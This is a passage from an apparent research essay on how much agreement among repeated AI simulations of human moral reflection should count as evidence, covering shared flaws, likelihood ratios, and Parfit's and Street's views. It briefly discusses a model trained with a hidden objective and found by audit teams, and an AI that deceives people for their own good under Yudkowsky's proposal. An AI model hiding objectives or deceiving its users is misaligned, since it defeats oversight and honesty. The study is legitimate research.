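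Khan and colleagues do not claim that measuring a model's values is impossible, and newer models may be more consistent. A survey also records a model's immediate answers, without the long reflection that Yudkowsky and Christiano had in mind. But a simulation that misrepresents people at the start is unlikely to predict where their reflection would lead.

Researchers could check a simulation's starting point against experiments with real people. For example, a model simulating the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study should start with about 79% of them preferring the gamble when the choices describe deaths, and about 32% when the choices describe people saved. If the two figures start out the same, the simulation is more stable than the people it represents, so its stability is not evidence about them.

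## What agreement between value extrapolations would show

Suppose researchers want to know whether the adults of one country would, after reflection, support a ban on farming animals for meat. They run a value extrapolation 1,000 times, using the same model to simulate people but varying the framing, the order of arguments and the starting population. Every run ends in support for the ban. How much this should persuade the researchers depends mostly on the chance that something all the runs share would have produced the same answer even if it were wrong.

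### A thousand runs on one model

The example is invented and its numbers are only illustrative. It rests on these assumptions:

- Before the runs, the researchers think there is a 50% chance that people would support the ban after the specified reflection.
- There is a 0.4 chance that the system has a flaw that makes every run endorse the ban, whatever people would really conclude. For instance, the simulating model might underestimate how attached people are to eating meat.
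- If people would support the ban, every run endorses it.
- A system without the flaw makes only occasional, unrelated mistakes, so it would practically never endorse an unwanted ban 1,000 times in a row.

The shared-flaw formula used for Perrin's experiments limits the likelihood ratio to 1/0.4, or 2.5. Odds of 1 to 1 therefore rise to at most 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. If a sound system wrongly endorsed the ban in half of its runs, the ratio would reach 2.50 after ten agreeing runs, and the other 990 would barely raise it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of simulated years. If all those reflections ran on one system with the same risk of a shared flaw, the limit would still be 2.5.

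Suppose another team builds a second system in a different way, with the same 0.4 chance of such a flaw, and all of its runs endorse the ban too. Complete agreement on a wrong answer now requires both systems to be flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both systems are flawed is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the second system is flawed in 80% of the cases where the first is, the chance is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32.

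| Runs that all endorse the ban | Highest likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| Two systems, independent flaws | 6.25 | 86% | 61% |
| Two systems, second flawed in 80% of cases where the first is | 3.1 | 76% | 44% |

So agreement from a second system is much stronger evidence than another thousand runs of the first if the two systems' flaws are separate, but only slightly stronger if their flaws mostly coincide. A researcher who initially gave a 20% chance that the ban is wanted should still think it more likely unwanted, unless the flaws are fairly independent.

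The direction of the flaw matters as well. Suppose the researchers consider five policies equally likely to be the one people would choose, and a flaw would make every run endorse the same policy, picked at random from the five. If people would choose the ban, the chance that all runs on one system endorse it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.68. If people would choose something else, the chance is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The ratio of the two chances is then 8.5, although the chance of a flaw is still 0.4.

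Researchers should therefore worry most about flaws that would favour the answer they got. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models learn people's implicit values along with their arguments, because training selects answers likely to satisfy users. If that is right, a simulation may tend to reach conclusions that users already approve of. Unanimous support for a policy most users like would then be weaker evidence than unanimous support for one they dislike.

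### Stable, correct or right

Someone might cite the 1,000 runs as evidence that the program is stable, that it correctly computes the specified reflection, or that this reflection yields the right values. The calculation above concerned only whether the program computes the reflection correctly.

The runs are strong evidence of stability. If 0.3% of the possible combinations of framing, order and population led to a different answer, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. But the evidence covers only the inputs the researchers varied, and only if the variations made a real difference to the simulation, since a program that printed "ban" regardless of its input would also give the same answer every time.

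The program computes the reflection correctly if its output matches what people would think if they went through a certain process. The main potential sources of error are the simulating model and its data, which are the same for every run on one system. Researchers can reduce the risk of such errors by using a second system, as in the table.

A second system may do little to show whether the reflection itself yields the right values. If both teams work from the same specification, their systems share its definition of better reflection, its stopping rule and its method of combining people. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the specified reflection would favour a ban even if a ban were wrong. The chance that two systems with otherwise independent flaws agree on a wrong answer could then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.33. This lowers the highest ratio from 6.25 to about 3, and adding more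 systems could not raise it above 5.

Agreement on a policy can also hide disagreement about values. As Forethought points out, people with very different moral views all want good health today because it is useful for almost any goal. One person might think a good life consists of pleasure and another that it consists of getting what one wants, but both would fund the same hospitals. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would consider a disaster. Similarly, some runs might support a ban on farming because of animals' pain and others because of the climate. Their results would differ if farmers learned to raise animals that feel no pain.

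Researchers can check for this by comparing the reasons that the simulated people give. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) made a similar comparison between language models that debated who was to blame. Pairs of models that agreed on the verdict cited more similar values than pairs that disagreed. However, the models had read one another's arguments, so their final verdicts were not independent.

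The runs might also agree only because they stopped early. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. If two people start at the same place and each take 100 one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically end up about 14 metres apart. After 10,000 steps, they will be about 140 metres apart. Forethought thinks humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people's present agreement is little evidence of where they would end up. The same would apply to agreement among 1,000 runs that each simulated a week of thought.

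### If the procedure defines the values

A defender of value extrapolation could reply that sharing a procedure is not an error if the procedure defines the values. If "the right values" means whatever a person would hold after a certain kind of reflection, every run should use that kind of reflection, just as everyone counting votes in an election should follow the same rules. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes a view of this sort, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would judge in reflective equilibrium that she does. She can still be mistaken about her reasons today, because she has not reached that state.

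The reply is sound but limited. It makes "correctly computes the reflection" and "finds the right values" the same claim, so the extra 0.2 risk disappears and the limit for two independent systems returns to 6.25. The risk from the simulating model remains, because it could still compute the reflection incorrectly, just as people can miscount votes even when the rules define who won.

But the reply requires a procedure, and people disagree about which one to use. Forethought lists several choices that any procedure has to settle:

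- how to resolve conflicts between a person's preferences, and whether consistency is a priority at all;
- how much weight to give to her first intuitions and how much to simple, powerful theories;
- which arguments count as persuasive;
- how far she is willing to move from her present views.

Different extrapolation procedures can give different results, just as majority voting can give a different result from weighing preferences by strength. Running one procedure a thousand times does not help someone choose between procedures.

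Some people reject settling the matter this way at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a single extrapolated volition for an AI to discover. *Position* (2026) argues for a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people for their own good if it concluded that an idealized humanity approved, whereas an AI that met this standard would not. Someone who thinks honesty should come first has no reason to change her mind because 1,000 runs came out in favor of the deception.

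The defender could let each person choose her own procedure, but a single fixed procedure would then compute the values only of people who would have chosen it. Or the defender could insist that one procedure is objectively correct for everyone. Forethought objects that this fits badly with the usual reason for defining values by people's attitudes, which is suspicion of objective moral facts. People who define values this way are best placed to give the defender's reply, but their suspicion gives them little reason to expect one procedure to suit everybody.

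A better response would be to run every procedure that people seriously favour. If every procedure endorsed the ban, people could accept the result without first agreeing on how to reflect. This is Levins's argument from a complete list of alternatives. The list may be manageable here because it has to include only the procedures that the people affected would accept.

### Parfit's hope of convergence

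The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes and that people can recognize them by intuition, so he would not have wanted to define values by a procedure. In *On What Matters* (2011), he predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, explains that Parfit needed this prediction because, if people would still disagree under such conditions, no one could reasonably suppose that she was special enough to see the truth when the others did not.

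Testing the prediction with perturbed runs requires deciding what counts as a distorting influence, which is difficult, as Parfit's treatment of Friedrich Nietzsche shows. Parfit thought nearly everyone already agrees that suffering is bad in itself for the person who suffers. Nietzsche seemed to deny this, and wrote that the discipline of suffering had caused every improvement in humanity so far. Parfit discounted his disagreement partly because he thought Nietzsche was struggling to come to terms with his own suffering and reasoned badly as a result.

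Janaway thinks Nietzsche had a consistent and plausible position. On this view, people have reason to want suffering they can make meaningful through growth, and reason not to want suffering they can't, so suffering as such has no fixed value. Whoever is right about Nietzsche, a researcher who discards each dissenting run as distorted will eventually have 1,000 runs that agree. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide what counts as a distortion before they see the answers.

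Parfit also tried to show that his versions of three rival moral theories already agree on the principles for judging acts. Kantians judge acts by principles that everyone could rationally choose as universal laws, contractualists by principles that no one could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists by principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

In his review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mark Schroeder objected that the three routes are less separate than the image suggests. To get from the Kantian principle to rule consequentialism, Parfit relied on his own views about what reasons people have and how impartial reasons weigh against reasons to favour oneself or one's family. Parfit defended these views, but not on Kantian grounds. If Kantians reject them, his argument uses assumptions they do not accept to link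 rule consequentialism to a principle they may not hold.

Schroeder contrasts this with the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick tried to show that intuitionists, who believe that people can grasp basic moral principles directly, would arrive at utilitarianism using only their own principles. Had he succeeded, the two sides would have agreed without a shared premise from outside. Schroeder allows that Parfit's argument could still show that the combined theory is good. But the agreement of the three theories does not count as three separate reasons to believe it.

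### Values that evolution shaped

Street gives a reason to doubt agreement even when nobody arranged it. People across cultures tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. Natural selection acted mainly on basic feelings about what a situation demands, and culture and reasoning then built on those feelings. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men might sometimes feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not resent it. People's considered moral judgments would presumably have been different too.

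Street argues that reflection cannot be relied on to correct evolution's influence on people's values, because they can assess a value judgment only by using other value judgments. If evolution has distorted all of these judgments, reflection is like "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

Perturbed runs have the same limitation. Replacing city A with city B does not change the influence of evolution, because both populations have the same ancestors. To vary that influence, a researcher could start from imaginary beings with lion-like feelings. Forethought suggests thinking about moral realism similarly, by asking whether aliens and AIs would converge with humans under the right conditions, or whether humans would converge only with one another.

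Such a run would be hard to do with a language model. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems absorb moral regularities from human writing, and that these regularities reflect people's evolved practices. A model that imitates a reasoning lion may therefore still use human standards for what counts as a good argument. *Against Coercion* presents this inheritance as good for AI safety, and adds that artificial agents might develop similar values on their own wherever cooperation benefits them. That kind of agreement would be evidence that the values help agents cooperate, but it would not show that they are right in Parfit's sense.

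Street argues against the belief that values exist independently of people's attitudes. She does not conclude that human values are mostly wrong. She offers defenders of the belief two options. They can deny that evolution had any connection with the moral truth, but then people could be right only by luck, like sailors who drift to Bermuda. Or they can propose that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Judging that they should protect their children leads people to do so, which helps the children survive whether or not the judgment is true.

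She prefers the view that values depend on attitudes. On that view, evolution supplied the material that people reflect on, so its influence is not a flaw. So whether shared evolution makes human agreement pseudo-robust depends on what values are, and perturbed runs cannot settle that.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends independent values by asking what follows if a moral claim is true and what follows if it is false. He argues that the realist can accept one of Street's two options in each case, so her dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already had. This may save realism but not the argument from agreement, because if evolution would have led people to accept the claim in either case, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1.

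In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a doubt about reflective equilibrium that does not depend on evolution. Rawls knew that everyday judgments contain "irregularities and distortions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so his method starts only from judgments that people make in good conditions. But a person could be calm, informed and confident, and still judge that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. If she then adjusts her other beliefs to fit, she may follow the method perfectly and end with an unreasonable view. Kelly and McGrath concluded that much depends on whether the starting judgments are reasonable, which the method does not guarantee.

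Changing the order of arguments would not help this person, because she brings the same judgment to every run. Her case is also a problem for the reply that a procedure defines the right values. A defender of that reply would have to either accept that random killing is sometimes right for her or add a rule about which starting points are allowed. Every run would then share that rule, and people could disagree about it.

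### What disagreement shows

Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret. Suppose that the researchers vary only the framing and the order of arguments, and that 600 runs endorse the ban while 400 reject it. If the specified reflection has one correct result, the researchers can conclude that at least 400 runs are wrong, whatever flaws the runs share, without knowing which result is correct. If all 1,000 runs agree, the researchers can't conclude that any are wrong, since all could be right or all could be wrong.

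The same reasoning does not apply to changes that ought to matter. If city B depends on cattle farming, its people may really want something different.

The reflection may also have no single result. In that case the program may be working properly, and the split has exposed a gap in the specification. Either way, the researchers could no longer claim that careful reflection leads to a ban.

A split rules out the flaw in the original example, which would have made every run endorse the ban. It can also help the researchers find the source of the problem. If nearly all the runs that reject the ban begin with the argument about farmers' jobs, the researchers can examine how the simulated people handle the first argument they hear. A split would also give an AI meant to act on the result a good reason to wait, as Yudkowsky wanted it to do when people's wishes were too unpredictable.

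### Ways to test the shared assumptions

Researchers have tried several remedies on parts of the problem, though not on a full value extrapolation, since none exists.

The most direct remedy is to replace the fixed elements one by one. Researchers have already done this on a small scale in simulations of reflective equilibrium, using different weights and four versions of the model. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* found that the rules under which language models debate affect their moral judgments. A team that used one debate format in every run would therefore be holding fixed a factor that affects those judgments. Researchers would also need to replace several elements together, since the group selection models could have passed tests that changed one assumption at a time.

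Researchers could also plant flaws, as software engineers do to find out how many mistakes their tests catch. For example, a team could train the simulating model to exaggerate how readily people defer to experts, then repeat the perturbed runs. If the runs still all agreed, the team would know that perturbed runs do not detect flaws of this kind.

Suppose outside auditors, who do not know which systems have planted flaws, find 70% of the flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they then examine the original system and find nothing, the chance that it has a flaw falls from 0.4 to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.6), or about 0.17. The highest likelihood ratio rises from 2.5 to 6, nearly as much as a fully independent second system would provide. But the auditors may find less than 70% of real flaws, because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and real ones may be harder to find.

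In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried this kind of test on a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. That is encouraging for audits in general, but the teams knew there was something to look for.

Tests on cases with known answers could show whether a program computes reflection correctly. The simplest are cases a person can work out by hand, such as Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond, in which the program must give Fred box B to pass. Harder cases could come from real people who changed their minds after learning something, as long as the simulating model's training data did not include the outcome.

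No comparable test exists for whether the extrapolated values are right. *Position* notes that people can check an AI's accuracy and competence against outside facts today, but cannot do the same for the output of an extrapolation. Researchers could test it on moral questions that seem to have obvious answers, but that would assume present opinion is correct. An examiner in 1750 might have counted the view that slavery is acceptable as a correct answer, and a program that extrapolated values well would have failed for rejecting it.

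Finally, researchers could compare simulated deliberation with real deliberation. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Researchers could simulate the same people from their answers to the first survey and try to predict their answers to the second.

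The team should compare changes of opinion as well as final opinions. Suppose that 80 of 100 participants keep their view of a ban, 15 come to support it and 5 come to oppose it. A simulation in which nobody changes their mind would predict 80 people's final opinions correctly, even though it doesn't model how deliberation changes opinions.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them with a language model. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The study didn't test whether the simulations could predict how argument would change people's current views.

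*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a process in which people do some real reflection. A language model interviews them about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews are meant to get past slogans to what a person pays attention to when deciding. Researchers then build a graph from people's judgments about how values compare in particular situations, and use it to identify the values that the group considers wisest. The results could serve as a check on simulated reflection, but if the same language model conducted the interviews and ran the simulation, it could bias both in the same direction.

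Real deliberation also lasts only hours or days, far less than the reflection an extrapolation is supposed to predict. Forethought illustrates the gap with the example of someone trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A simulation might accurately predict what the priest would think after a weekend of discussion but still be wrong about what he would think after learning everything that has happened since.
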